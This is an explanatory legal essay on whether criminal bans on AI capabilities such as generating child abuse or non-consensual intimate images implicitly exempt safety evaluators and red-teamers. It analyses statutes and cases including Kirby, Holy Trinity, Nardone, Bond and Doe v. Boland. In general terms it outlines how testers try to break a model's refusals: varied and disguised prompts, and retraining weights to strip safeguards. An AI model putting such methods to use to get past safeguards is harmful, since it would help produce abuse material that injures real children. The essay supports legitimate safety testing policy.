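# Do bans on dangerous AI capabilities leave room for safety evaluators? Implied exemptions for testing and red-teaming

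## What does an evaluator do that a ban on an AI capability may forbid?

Legislatures have long banned some dangerous things outright, such as chemical weapons and machine guns. Some now do the same with artificial intelligence, making it an offence to build, possess, supply or use a system that can do a particular harmful thing, or to make or keep what the system produces. The leading examples concern two kinds of images. The first is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including synthetic pictures where the law covers them. The second is non-consensual intimate material, meaning realistic sexual or nude depictions of an identifiable person who did not agree to them.

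A law that bans an AI capability can make it difficult to check AI systems for safety, because the direct way to find out whether a system can do the forbidden thing is to try to make it do so. An *evaluator* is a person or body, inside or outside the company that built an AI system, that measures what the system can do. *Red-teaming* is evaluation in which the tester acts as an attacker would and tries to make the system do what it should not. The term comes from computer security, where a red team has authority to attack the organisation's systems, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). In AI, the term also covers work by outside researchers who may have no such permission.

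A *blanket ban* uses general wording to forbid an act or a capability to everyone. Sometimes the legislature adds an *express carve-out*, an exception written into the law, for groups such as police officers or licensed laboratories. An *implied exemption* is an exception that a court or regulator finds in a law whose text does not state it. Whether an evaluator needs an implied exemption depends on what she does.

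### One test, step by step

Suppose a company plans to release a model that generates images from text. The company has trained the model to refuse requests for sexual images of children, and it hires an outside evaluator to test whether a determined user could get them anyway.

The evaluator first needs access to the model. The company might open an account for her on its servers or send her a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If it sends the weights, she possesses the model and the company has supplied it. That may matter a good deal under a law that forbids image-generators, though not under one that forbids only images. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that supplying a generative model can itself expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk.

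Next she writes prompts, asking plainly, then in slang, then in another language, then through a chain of innocent-looking requests. Each of these may count as an attempt to obtain an illegal picture. Section 2252A, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, sets the same range of penalties for attempting to receive or possess CSAM as for actually receiving or possessing it. If she has the model's weights, she may also adapt the model by retraining it a little on lawful material to see how easily its refusals can be removed, since anyone who downloads it could do the same.

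Then the model gives way and a picture appears. In England the *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it an offence to "make" an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, and prosecutors read the word broadly. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the police chiefs treats downloading an image, or creating any electronic copy of one, as making it. If the file stays on her disk she also possesses it, which the Crown Prosecution Service lists as a separate offence. In the United States she may have received the image, possessed it and accessed it with intent to view, all of which section 2252A covers. (Whether a wholly synthetic picture meets the American definitions is a question with some nuances, but such material is generally illegal, as Mithani reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025).)

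The evaluator then has to report to the client. If she attaches the picture to her report, or shows it to the engineer who will fix the fault, that may count as distributing or showing it. If she sends back the retrained model, she is supplying it. When the company releases the product, it is placing the product on the market, which European Union law on prohibited AI practices treats as a separate breach, alongside putting a system into service and using it.

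Many teams avoid this problem by testing something else. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from an industry body that works against online child abuse, describes tests that use lawful content and scenarios as stand-ins for illegal ones. It says that the legal limits restrict what such tests can reveal, and that a test may produce illegal material unintentionally. One common stand-in is to check whether a model can draw a child and can draw a nude adult, on the assumption that a model able to do both can combine them. Removing one of these concepts from the training data may not eliminate the risk. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani of preliminary results from a model whose training data her team had filtered to remove about 94 percent of one concept, such as images of children.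 The model could still draw a child wearing glasses. Testing the two abilities separately can therefore show an evaluator that a risk exists, but not how often the safeguards fail when someone asks for the illegal material itself.

### Why a good motive does not change the act

Criminal law generally distinguishes people's motives from what they know and intend. For the English offence of making an indecent image of a child, the Crown Prosecution Service requires a deliberate act, with knowledge that the image was, or was likely to be, such an image. That protects someone who comes across one by accident, but an evaluator acts deliberately. She may hope that the model will refuse, but that hope is not the legal test. *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (Sidhu, 2025), a survey for the United States Congress, describes the hierarchy of mental states in the Model Penal Code,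 a template that American courts often consult. Under the Code, a person acts *knowingly* if she is highly certain that a result will follow, even if she does not desire it.

The evaluator may have a limited argument at the very start, because before the first success she does not know whether the model will comply, and she is running the test to find out. That argument weakens with each picture the model produces, and it does not help her once a picture is on her screen and she decides to keep it as evidence.

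Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, writes in a New York Times op-ed that current laws do not correctly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users (excerpted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*). The British government took a similar view of its own law. Its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) states that because creating and possessing child abuse images is a crime, developers "can't carry out safety testing on AI models". The government was then promoting a new testing defence and had reason to put the problem strongly, so its statement is better evidence of what officials believed than of how a court would have ruled.

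### Bans on outputs, tools, access and purposes

How exposed the evaluator is depends on where the legislature has put the ban.

Output bans, such as the 1978 Act and section 2252A, forbid the thing a system produces. Leaving attempts aside, an evaluator breaks one only if her test gets the model to produce the forbidden output. Oddly, this makes it a crime to test a dangerous model but not a safe one.

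A tool ban forbids the system itself. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, and the maximum sentence is five years. The section did not come into force at Royal Assent, and the official text of July 2026 still marks it as prospective. Another British provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a generator of sham intimate images. Under a tool ban, an evaluator can be guilty without producing a picture. Under section 72, her guilt depends largely on whether the model counts as a thing "for use" in creating such images. A general-purpose model that can make them was not obviously made for that purpose, but a copy she has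 retrained to stop refusing looks considerably closer to one that was.

Access bans, usually found in computer-crime law, forbid entering a system without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which Sidhu summarises, a police officer had looked up records for a private purpose, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not "exceeded authorized access", because he was entitled to enter that part of the database. A company can therefore keep an evaluator it hires from breaking an access ban by giving her permission. It can't do the same for an output ban, because nobody can consent on the public's behalf to the making of CSAM. Researchers whom no company has invited lack even permission for access, and Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Breaking a company's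 terms is not automatically a crime, but a researcher who does so can lose her account or be sued.

A purpose ban forbids an act only when someone does it for a forbidden end. The American chemical-weapons statute, for example, excludes uses intended for a peaceful purpose. An evaluator is best placed under this type of ban because the offence depends on her reason for acting, so the only remaining dispute is about proving that reason.

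### Six routes past a silent law

If the law has no express carve-out for her, she can still try one of six routes.

1. A court may define the banned thing narrowly, so that what she handled falls outside it. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), as Sidhu recounts, the Supreme Court held that a rifle with a bump stock, an accessory that lets it fire almost like an automatic weapon, is not a "machinegun", because it does not fire several shots by a single function of the trigger.

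2. She may lack the mental element, the knowledge or intention that the prosecution must prove. The auditing firm Arthur Andersen told its staff to destroy documents before an investigation, and in 2005 the Supreme Court held that only people conscious of wrongdoing could "knowingly ... corruptly persuade" others to do that. Section 2252A has "knowingly" without "corruptly", which makes the argument much harder for an evaluator of image models.

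3. A court may find that the ban's purpose does not reach her, or that applying it to her would be absurd. Under the *absurdity doctrine*, judges do not apply general words where the result would be one no legislature could have meant. The Congressional Research Service (2018) opens its guide to interpretation with a well-worn imaginary rule, "No vehicles in the park", and asks about bicycles, baby strollers and drones. An ambulance on its way to an injured jogger is an easier case than any of them.

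4. A general defence, one available for many different offences, may excuse her. Someone who smashes a car window to free a trapped child has damaged property, and the defence of necessity may still save her from conviction.

5. The constitution may limit the ban. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* describes, the Supreme Court struck down a prohibition on virtual child pornography that involved no real children. Congress then wrote a replacement that reaches only obscene material.

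6. Prosecutors may simply leave her alone. This is *enforcement discretion*, and it does not make the act lawful. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, a policy that Longpre and colleagues hold up as a model for AI.

The purpose argument comes closest to an implied exemption for evaluators as such, but judges disagree about how much weight to give it. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) explains that the two main schools of interpretation in American courts, purposivism and textualism, both aim to defer to the legislature. Purposivists do this by giving more weight to the problem the legislature set out to solve, while textualists give more weight to the words it enacted.

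*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows the promise and the limits of the argument. A woman had spread caustic chemicals on things her husband's lover was likely to touch, and prosecutors charged her under the chemical-weapons statute. The Court refused to turn a law about war and terrorism into "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime". But it relied heavily on the principle that local crime belongs to the states unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and an evaluator of image models usually has no comparable principle to invoke.

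### Listed exceptions and doubtful words

Two rules of thumb will come up whenever a court considers these arguments, and they often pull in opposite directions.

The maxim *expressio unius* holds that expressing one thing implies excluding others, so if a law lists some exceptions, a court may infer that the legislature meant to allow no more. Section 2252A has such a list. A person charged with possessing CSAM has a defence if she had fewer than three images and promptly, in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to a law-enforcement agency, without letting anyone else see them. Congress evidently considered people who come by the material innocently and gave them only a narrow defence. An evaluator who runs ten thousand prompts and keeps the failures for the engineers can't use it, and *expressio unius* suggests that a court should not create another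 for her.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* supports a similar but weaker inference. The defences to its tool ban cover the intelligence services, people who assist the regulator OFCOM with online safety, and anyone who acts to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Testers are not listed, but an evaluator could argue that she is acting to prevent crime. If she is right, she does not need an unwritten exception.

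Under the *rule of lenity*, a court should choose the reading that favours the defendant where a criminal law remains ambiguous. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1820 that the strict construction of penal laws was "perhaps not much less old than construction itself". A modern example in Sidhu is *United States v. Santos* (2008), where a plurality of the Supreme Court read the "proceeds" of crime in a money-laundering statute as profits rather than all receipts, because that reading was kinder to defendants.

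Courts don't apply either rule automatically. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) describes all such canons as presumptions that a law's text and context can rebut, and adds that lenity applies only if the law is still ambiguous after the other tools of interpretation have been used. Lenity could therefore apply to an evaluator who retrains a model, because there is real doubt about whether that model is a thing "for use for" creating illegal images. It is less likely to help an evaluator charged with possessing a file that she deliberately saved, since that is hardly ambiguous. And if a court has already used a list of exceptions to settle what the law means, it may find no ambiguity left. Expressio unius can also help the accused, since a ban that lists only making and supplying probably doesn't cover someone who merely possesses.

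### A defence afterwards, or an assurance beforehand

Every route so far, apart from a prosecutor's published promise, helps the evaluator only after she has run the test and the police or a prosecutor has taken an interest. She can then raise a *defence*, which is an answer to an accusation. But she and her employer usually want *advance assurance*, a reliable answer before the test that nobody will prosecute her for it.

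English law gives a defence to a person who makes an indecent image because it was necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings. She must prove the defence, and the authorities consider whether she had an identified role or duty, how fast she reported the image, how securely she stored it, and whether she copied no more than she needed. The Crown Prosecution Service's memorandum on this defence is written for people who find images and report them. It fits evaluators awkwardly, because measuring how often a model fails means setting out to produce images, perhaps many of them. The memorandum also warns that people who seek out such material with no legitimate duty to do so will be liable to prosecution.

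Organisations that must often handle the material can get firmer protection. Senior police officers or the National Crime Agency can authorise particular work in writing, and that work would not be subject to a criminal investigation as long as the organisation keeps to the conditions. Anyone who wilfully breaks the conditions loses that protection.

The difference affects which tests people run. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse, has the expertise to do more red-teaming of image models. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn holds back because of "so much uncertainty" about which parts of the work are legally risky. Thorn might still hold back even if a lawyer thought its chances at trial were excellent.

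The usual proposal is a *safe harbour*, a stated set of conditions under which a tester will not face prosecution, a lawsuit or the loss of her account. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks American states to enact one for good-faith efforts to prevent CSAM. Pfefferkorn would prefer a narrow federal statute. She also suggests that the Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" protecting red-teaming. This would be quicker to obtain than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw it at any time.

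## When have courts read an unwritten exception into a ban?

An evaluator without a safe harbour or comfort letter may have to ask a court to read an unwritten exception into the ban. American judges have been finding such exceptions in laws since the nineteenth century. But the people they excused usually had other legal support, such as a warrant or a constitutional principle, which an evaluator often won't have.

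### The sheriff and the surgeon

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Kirby* (1868) arose from the arrest of a mail carrier named Farris, whom a grand jury in Kentucky had indicted for murder. A county court ordered the sheriff, Kirby, to arrest Farris, and Kirby and his posse did so aboard a steamboat carrying the mail from Louisville to Cincinnati. Federal prosecutors then charged them under an 1825 Act, which set a fine of up to $100 for anyone who "knowingly and willfully" obstructed or delayed the mail or its carrier.

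The Act had no exception for sheriffs. According to a fuller U.S. Supreme Court report of the case, the government's lawyer cited an 1810 ruling against an innkeeper. The innkeeper had held on to the horses that pulled the mail because he had a claim for their keep. The judge said a law with the same wording "has introduced no exceptions".

The Supreme Court sided with Kirby anyway, for two reasons. First, it held that the Act covered people who meant to obstruct the mail, and did not cover "acts lawful in themselves" that unavoidably delayed it. Second, it said that courts reading any law should limit its general terms so that they do not lead to "injustice, oppression, or an absurd consequence", and should presume that the legislature intended whatever exceptions are needed to avoid those results.

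The point about intention is little help to an evaluator under an output ban. Kirby delayed the mail only as a side effect of making an arrest, but an evaluator who prompts a model for a forbidden picture intends to produce it.

The general rule helps her more, because of an example the Court gave. An old law of Bologna punished "whoever drew blood in the streets" with the utmost severity, but it did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed in a fit. This is an early professional exemption, because the surgeon was doing his job when he deliberately did exactly what the law forbade.

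The story is also a shaky precedent. Law and Religion Forum's *Blood in Bologna* (2013) traces it to a 1516 digest of legal arguments and leaves open whether it was a real case or a law professor's hypothetical. One early version adds that the law ordered judges to apply its words literally, without interpretation, which put the surgeon in real danger. The post also suggests that medieval judges may have found the case hard, since many people then thought that shedding blood was polluting even when a healer did it. The exception looks obvious only to someone who thinks the harm is the wounding rather than the bloodshed itself.

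Kirby also had the advantage of a warrant, which let the Court spare him without deciding who else might stop the mail. The innkeeper had only a private claim, and he lost. An evaluator working under a contract with an AI company falls between the two. If a statute or a regulator required the test, her position would be much closer to Kirby's.

### The pastor from England

The broadest version of the argument comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Holy Trinity Church v. U.S.* (1892). A New York church had hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector. Federal law forbade anyone to help a foreigner migrate under a contract "to perform labor or service of any kind", and the government sued the church for the penalty.

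The Court conceded that the contract fell within these words. It also saw "great force" in an *expressio unius* argument, since the law made exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not clergymen. It nevertheless ruled for the church, reasoning that a thing "may be within the letter of the statute and yet not within ..." because it lies outside the statute's spirit and its makers' intention.

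The Court pointed to several kinds of evidence for that intention. The law's title referred to "labor", a word people did not ordinarily use for preaching. People had petitioned Congress about employers who shipped in cheap, unskilled workers, and nobody had complained of too many ministers. A Senate committee had written that it would have preferred the phrase "manual labor", but had left the bill unchanged in the hope that it would pass before the session ended. It expected courts to read the bill that way anyway. The Court then argued at length that no American legislature could have meant to act against religion.

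An evaluator might cite *Holy Trinity* because the church won even though the law's list of exceptions did not cover it. If the hearings on an AI law were all about predators, she could similarly argue that the legislature was not targeting testers. But many modern judges distrust the decision. National Review calls its rule a "canon of nontextualism", and a textualist judge would probably consider only the list of exceptions.

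### Federal agents and the wiretapping ban

The argument that no legislature could have meant to hinder people working to protect the public can fail in court. The federal government lost *Nardone v. United States* (1937) in the U.S. Supreme Court after making nearly that argument.

Federal agents had tapped alcohol smugglers' telephones and testified about what they heard. Time's *Boards & Bureaus* reported that the trial record contained excerpts from 72 calls. The Communications Act of 1934 provided that "no person" could intercept a message and divulge it to "any person" without the sender's authority. The government argued that Congress probably had not wanted to hamper the detection of crime.

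Justice Owen Roberts, writing for a seven-to-two majority, answered that this was a question of policy for Congress, which might have thought it better to let some offenders escape than to have officers use methods "destructive of personal liberty". He also noted that the Act let telephone company employees disclose a message in response to a lawful subpoena, but the clause on intercepted messages had no such exception.

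In *Nardone*, Roberts described two situations in which a law's general words don't bind officials. The first is when the law would otherwise take away an established right of the government, such as its freedom from the usual time limits on lawsuits. A private evaluator has no such right to lose. The second is when applying the words to officials would be an "obvious absurdity", as when a speed limit is applied to a police officer chasing a criminal or to a fire engine answering an alarm. A private evaluator could try to argue that her case is like the fire engine's.

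The agents were also doing a forbidden act for the public good, but the Court did not exempt them. Unlike the firefighters, they were doing something that many people thought was itself a grave wrong. Few people think speed limits are meant to stop fire engines on their way to a fire, but it made sense for a ban on wiretapping to include wiretapping by officers. The Court relied on the principle that general words do bind the government when a law aims to prevent "injury and wrong".

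An evaluator therefore has to ask whether the legislature would object even to her making or having the forbidden thing. It might well object to child sexual abuse material, because a picture that uses a real child's face can injure the child whoever makes it. That harm counted against the expert witness in the Boland litigation. The legislature is less likely to object to an evaluator having an AI system that finds flaws in software, because the people who repair software need to find the same flaws.

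Justice George Sutherland's dissent comes close to the argument an evaluator would want to make. He saw a "manifest difference" between a private person who listens in out of curiosity and a responsible officer who is investigating crime. He also stressed that the Attorney General allowed tapping only in emergencies and with approval from senior officials. An evaluator with a secure laboratory and a written protocol could make a similar argument, but it failed even for law enforcement officers, and she would lack their official authority.

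### How absurd does the result have to be?

Courts apply the *absurdity doctrine* only when the ordinary meaning of a law's words covers what someone did. If the result would be absurd, the court narrows the words only as much as needed to avoid it. Whether a court will do this depends largely on how strange the result has to be, and the justices disagreed about that in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Public Citizen v. United States Department of Justice* (1989).

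The law in that case required a charter, public notice and open meetings for any committee "established or utilized" by the President or an agency to obtain advice. Since 1952 the Justice Department had been asking a committee of the American Bar Association for its confidential opinion of potential federal judges. The department plainly "utilized" that committee in the everyday sense of the word.

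Justice William Brennan, writing for five justices, found the question close but held that the law did not apply. He reasoned that a court may look beyond the text for evidence of what Congress intended when a literal reading compels "an odd result". He found such evidence in an earlier executive order with similar wording, which no administration had applied to the bar association's committee. Brennan also wanted to avoid a serious constitutional question about the President's power to choose judges.

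Many deliberate laws produce results that a court could call "odd", so that standard is easy to meet. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the outcome in *Public Citizen* but based his concurrence on the separation of powers. He would have limited the absurdity doctrine to results that Congress could not possibly have intended and that nearly anyone would recognise as absurd. Textualist judges generally prefer something like Kennedy's version. Under it, an evaluator can't win by showing that a ban is unwise, or that it makes safety work slower and more expensive. The result is not absurd if a sensible legislator could have accepted it.

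Brennan's use of official practice could still help her. If red-teaming had gone on openly for years under a similarly worded law, and no authority had treated it as an offence, a court might take that as evidence of what the words meant, though not strong evidence. In *Nardone*, the government showed that Congress knew federal departments had tapped telephones and had declined to pass several bills against the practice, but the Court still applied the words as written.

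### Bond and Scalia's objection

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) is the most useful recent case for a safety evaluator, though the defendant was not one. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread chemicals, one of them stolen from her employer, where her husband's lover would touch them. She went to the woman's home at least 24 times but caused only a minor burn on the woman's thumb. Bond pleaded guilty to using a chemical weapon but kept her right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

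The statute seemed to cover what she did. Congress had defined a chemical weapon to include any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, and the exception for peaceful purposes hardly applied.

Chief Justice John Roberts replied that Congress legislates against a background of unexpressed presumptions, because some things "go without saying". Courts presume, for instance, that a crime inherited from the common law requires a guilty mind, that federal statutes do not apply abroad, and that local crime is a matter for the states. Roberts found that the statute defined "chemical weapon" far more broadly than people ordinarily understand the term. He treated this mismatch as an ambiguity and used the presumption about local crime to resolve it in Bond's favour.

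Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should go free but thought this reading of the statute was wrong. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined that part of his opinion, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* syllabus. Scalia argued that because Congress had defined "chemical weapon," the term's ordinary meaning was no reason to doubt the definition. He also thought a judge could not call a clear text ambiguous because its consequences were surprising. Dorf on Law's *Why Can't Consequences Create Ambiguity?* (2014) identifies the role of consequences as the issue that divided the two sides. Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Bond v. United States* finds Scalia persuasive on this point and argues that even if the Court was right to demand a clear statement from Congress, the broad definition seems to have been one.

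Scalia's approach still protected Bond, but on constitutional grounds. He read the statute to cover her, so he had to decide whether Congress had the power to pass it. According to Rosenkranz in *Justice Scalia's masterful concurrence in Bond v. United States*, six justices held that the statute did not cover her, and the other three held that Congress had no power to pass it. The constitutional argument does not help an evaluator charged under a ban that the legislature had the power to enact.

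Scalia's objection is serious for AI laws, which tend to have long definitions. If a legislature bans an "image generator" and defines it as any software capable of producing certain pictures, an evaluator will struggle to argue that her test copy isn't one. She would do better under a ban on "AI weapons" that left the term undefined, because a judge could then consider, as Roberts did, what people ordinarily mean by it.

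Even on Roberts's approach, the presumption that saved Bond depended on the kind of crime she had committed, and it would have protected any other local poisoner too. An evaluator, by contrast, wants an exception based on who she is and why she acted. Dorf on Law raises the concern that Roberts may have "planted a time bomb" in the form of a general clear-statement rule for federal laws on matters traditionally left to the states. If courts extended the rule that far, it might protect some evaluators from prosecution under a federal ban, but not under a state one.

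### Does the doctrine let judges rewrite the bargain?

The legal scholar John Manning objects to the absurdity doctrine as a whole because legislation is a product of bargaining. An awkward or overbroad text may have been needed to get enough votes, and a judge who narrows it to make it more sensible may be giving one side something it failed to win.

In *Holy Trinity*, the Senate committee preferred the words "manual labor" but didn't propose them, because an amendment might have kept the bill from passing that session. The Court then read the law more or less as if the amendment had been adopted. Every senator might have accepted that change, but the committee never put it to them, and the text that both houses passed and the President signed covered "labor or service of any kind".

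*Bond* contains one reply to Manning. If legislators know that courts read criminal laws against certain background presumptions, those presumptions are part of what they agreed to. On this view, Congress agreed to Kirby's exception when it passed the postal law in 1825, since nobody voting on it would have thought it necessary to mention murder warrants. The reply works well for old and familiar presumptions but is much weaker for AI red-teaming, which is too new for a legislator to have taken an exception for granted.

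Defenders of the doctrine can also say that legislators do not foresee everything, and that a court isn't respecting any bargain either when it applies general words to a case nobody thought of. The legislature can overrule the court by passing a clearer law. This defense seems right when the issue never came up. But a court cannot tell from a statute's silence whether legislators forgot about testers or quietly decided against them. If the record shows that the legislature voted down a proposed testing exception, Manning's objection becomes very hard to answer.

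### An evaluator under a one-sentence ban

Suppose a legislature enacts a one-sentence ban with no definitions or exceptions: "Whoever knowingly creates an AI capability to design lethal toxins commits an offence." Whether an evaluator is liable under it depends largely on how she tests.

An evaluator who only puts questions to a finished model and scores its answers probably doesn't need an exception. The developer created whatever capability the model has, and measuring a capability doesn't normally create it. Reading "creates" to cover clever prompts that bring out an ability nobody had seen before would stretch the word a long way, though a prosecutor could argue for it. If the court was left in doubt, the rule of lenity would favour the evaluator.

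The evaluator has a weaker case if she wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. She might retrain a copy until it stops refusing, or connect it to chemistry software. The altered copy can do something the original could not, so "creates" describes her work rather well, and she has to rely on the argument that applying the ban to her would be absurd.

Her best argument is that the ban would defeat itself, because a developer can't reliably obey it without knowing what its models can do, and sometimes the only good way to find out is to run this sort of test. This argument is stronger than the government's losing one in *Nardone*, where the wiretapping ban made it harder to enforce *other* laws, such as those against smuggling. A ban on this test would make it harder to comply with the same law that contains the ban. Her case would be stronger still if a separate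 law required developers to test for the capability, since obeying one law would then mean breaking the other, much as it would have for Kirby.

The argument weakens if the test has a tolerable substitute. Perhaps she could measure the model's skill at designing harmless molecules and use that to estimate its skill at designing harmful ones. A legislature might reasonably accept a rougher estimate in return for fewer dangerous copies. Under Kennedy's version of the doctrine, that explanation alone could defeat her argument.

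She also has to tell the court where her exception would end. That means saying whether it covers a company's own staff, a graduate student, or a hobbyist who says after his arrest that he was testing, and whether the tester must lock up the altered copy and when she must delete it. In *Kirby* the warrant set the limits of the exception, and in the Bologna story the sick man's need for treatment did. For AI testing, a judge would have to invent the limits. That would look a lot like drafting a licensing scheme, which Manning would leave to the legislature.

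A researcher who trains a new model to have the capability so that she can study it has the weakest case for an exception. Her purpose may be admirable, but she has made the thing the legislature wanted nobody to make, and someone could steal it. A legislature could sensibly decide to forbid this even to well-meaning people, as with wiretapping by federal agents.

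## When have courts refused to read in an exception for professionals?

One of the court cases closest to an evaluator's situation is *Doe et al v. Boland* (2011). Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer and technology expert, had made illegal images to show courts what photo-editing software could do. Judge Dan Polster found no evidence that Boland had used the images for anything except defending people accused of crimes, but still ordered him to pay $300,000.

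### The expert witness and his exhibits

In early 2004 Boland was testifying for defendants charged with possessing CSAM. He wanted to show that viewers can't tell whether such a picture depicts a real child, so the defendants might not have known what they had. He downloaded ordinary photographs of children from a stock-photo website and altered them so that the children appeared to be engaged in sex acts. Two of the children were girls aged five and six. He displayed the original and altered versions in court.

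Federal law treats an altered, or "morphed", picture as child pornography if it makes an identifiable child appear to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors raised this problem with Boland's exhibits near the end of a hearing in a federal court in Oklahoma that April. The judge replied that Boland had prepared the exhibits at the court's order, but told him to delete them. Boland kept them. According to Judge McKeague in *In re Boland* (2020), Boland then telephoned federal prosecutors in Cleveland to ask whether they also thought the exhibits were illegal, but nobody called back. Fearing prosecution, he shipped his computer to his mother in Ohio. He went on using the exhibits in Ohio courts until January 2005.

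The FBI searched Boland's home, and in 2007 he signed a pre-trial diversion agreement, under which prosecutors held off for 18 months in return for certain conditions. He admitted knowingly possessing child pornography and published an apology in the *Cleveland Bar Journal*. The agreement spared him a criminal trial but did not prevent a lawsuit on behalf of the two girls. Their parents, who had learned of the pictures from the prosecutors, sued him that September under a federal law that presumes at least $150,000 in damages for each victim. His published admission made it hard for him to deny that he had broken the law.

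### Why neither the court's order nor Ohio law protected him

Polster first ruled for Boland in 2009. He thought it unfair to impose "crushing damages" on an expert who was responding to a federal court, and he worried that defendants' right to counsel would suffer if experts could not prepare such exhibits. He also pointed to an exception in Ohio law for court use. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed him. In *Doe Ex Rel. Lora v. Boland* (2011), Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the federal child pornography laws contain no exception for expert witnesses and that no common-law exemption applied.

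Sutton reviewed the Oklahoma judge's order, which had told the defence before the hearing to have its expert ready to discuss the cost, time and skill needed to produce virtual images. The order didn't call for a new picture of a real child, and Boland had never sought permission to make one. The judge's helpful remark came only after Boland had made the images. An evaluator could make the same mistake, because a contract or official letter that asks her to "assess whether the model can produce illegal images" doesn't obviously permit her to produce any.

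Boland also argued that the court should read the law narrowly to avoid a conflict with the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees criminal defendants a lawyer. Sutton replied that courts do this only when a statute is ambiguous, and that there was no conflict anyway. A man on trial for a stabbing, he wrote, can't stab someone else during the trial to show that his knife was too short to kill. Federal law sometimes lets people in the justice system possess contraband, but Sutton thought that this never extended to making it. That distinction is bad for red-teamers, since a successful test of an image model nearly always makes a new image. It is less of a problem for people who search a training dataset for illegal pictures, because they don't make new ones, though they would still need some law that lets them handle what they find.

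The wording of the Ohio exception looks more promising. It covers a bona fide "medical, scientific, educational, religious, governmental, judicial, or other proper purpose" (*Boland v. Holder*, 6th Cir. 2012), and an evaluator in Ohio would probably call her work scientific. But Sutton held that Boland had no bona fide need for these particular pictures, because he could have made his point without them.

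In a separate lawsuit, *Boland v. Holder*, Boland asked the courts to stop the federal government from prosecuting conduct that Ohio's exception allows, and he lost that case too. When he later asked the Supreme Court to review the damages the girls had won, government lawyers urged it to refuse. In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Verrilli, Delery and colleagues compared Ohio's exception to state medical marijuana laws, which leave Congress free to make the same conduct a federal crime. An evaluator exempted by state law therefore still needs a federal exemption.

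### What Sutton made of Congress's silence

Sutton's reasoning was much like *expressio unius*, though he never used the phrase. In 2006 Congress required the government or the court to keep custody of any child pornography in a criminal case, and let the defence examine it only at a government facility. Sutton thought that if Congress didn't trust defence lawyers to hold existing pictures, it was hardly surprising that it had not let experts create new ones. He also cited federal drug law, which expressly protects officials who are lawfully enforcing it. When Congress expressly protects officials but not experts, it is harder for a court to infer an exception for experts.

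The 2006 law is weaker evidence than Sutton suggested. Congress passed it two years after Boland made his exhibits, and ten years after it banned morphed images, so it shows what a later Congress thought. Section 2252A itself would have been stronger evidence. It has a narrow defence for people who promptly destroy or report fewer than three images, which did not cover Boland because he had altered at least four and kept them.

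The government's lawyers argued that Congress could have exempted conduct that state law protects but had not done so. They added that federal law does not let an expert in a drug case manufacture drugs, or an expert in a counterfeiting case print money.

Sutton did accept some unwritten exceptions. Boland had warned that if he was liable, everyone in the justice system who handled such evidence would be too. Sutton answered that the common law has long protected judges, grand jurors and prosecutors from lawsuits over their official work, and that courts presume Congress leaves such immunities in place unless it clearly abolishes them. Witnesses are also immune, but only for what they say in court, and Boland had made the pictures beforehand. A statute with no written immunities can therefore still be subject to long-established unwritten ones. AI red-teaming has no such history, and the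 immunities Sutton discussed apply to lawsuits rather than prosecutions.

Sutton also considered whether Congress had never expected the law to catch someone like Boland. He wrote that perhaps it hadn't, but that Congress might instead have wanted to spare every victim a painful hearing about damages, however the picture was made. Because that explanation was rational, he would not draw a line that the statute's words did not support. He quoted the Supreme Court's reminder in a medical-marijuana case that judges "interpret, rather than author, the federal criminal code". His reasoning is close to Justice Kennedy's strict version of the absurdity doctrine.

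### When making the picture is the injury

The case went back to Polster. The girls had never seen the pictures and did not know about the lawsuit, so Boland now argued that they had suffered no "personal injury". Polster disagreed. He thought Boland was in effect trying to escape liability because the girls' parents had sensibly kept the pictures from them. Polster had also changed his mind about fairness, and wrote that Boland "knew what he was doing".

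The Sixth Circuit upheld the award. In *Doe et al. v. Boland* (2012), Judge Sutton compared the pictures to a defamatory statement, which can damage someone's reputation whether or not she hears of it. Sutton reasoned that the girls were injured when Boland created the images, so it made no difference that he had shown them only in courtrooms and had never sent them electronically. He added that if viewers can't tell a morphed picture from a real one, as Boland had testified, the morphed one can do much the same damage to the child.

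Sutton accepted that Boland had meant to help defendants and not to hurt children. His reasoning still leaves little room for an evaluator who uses a real child's photograph to test whether an app will produce a nude image of the child. On Sutton's account, creating the image injures the child, even if the evaluator encrypts it, shows it to nobody and deletes it within the hour.

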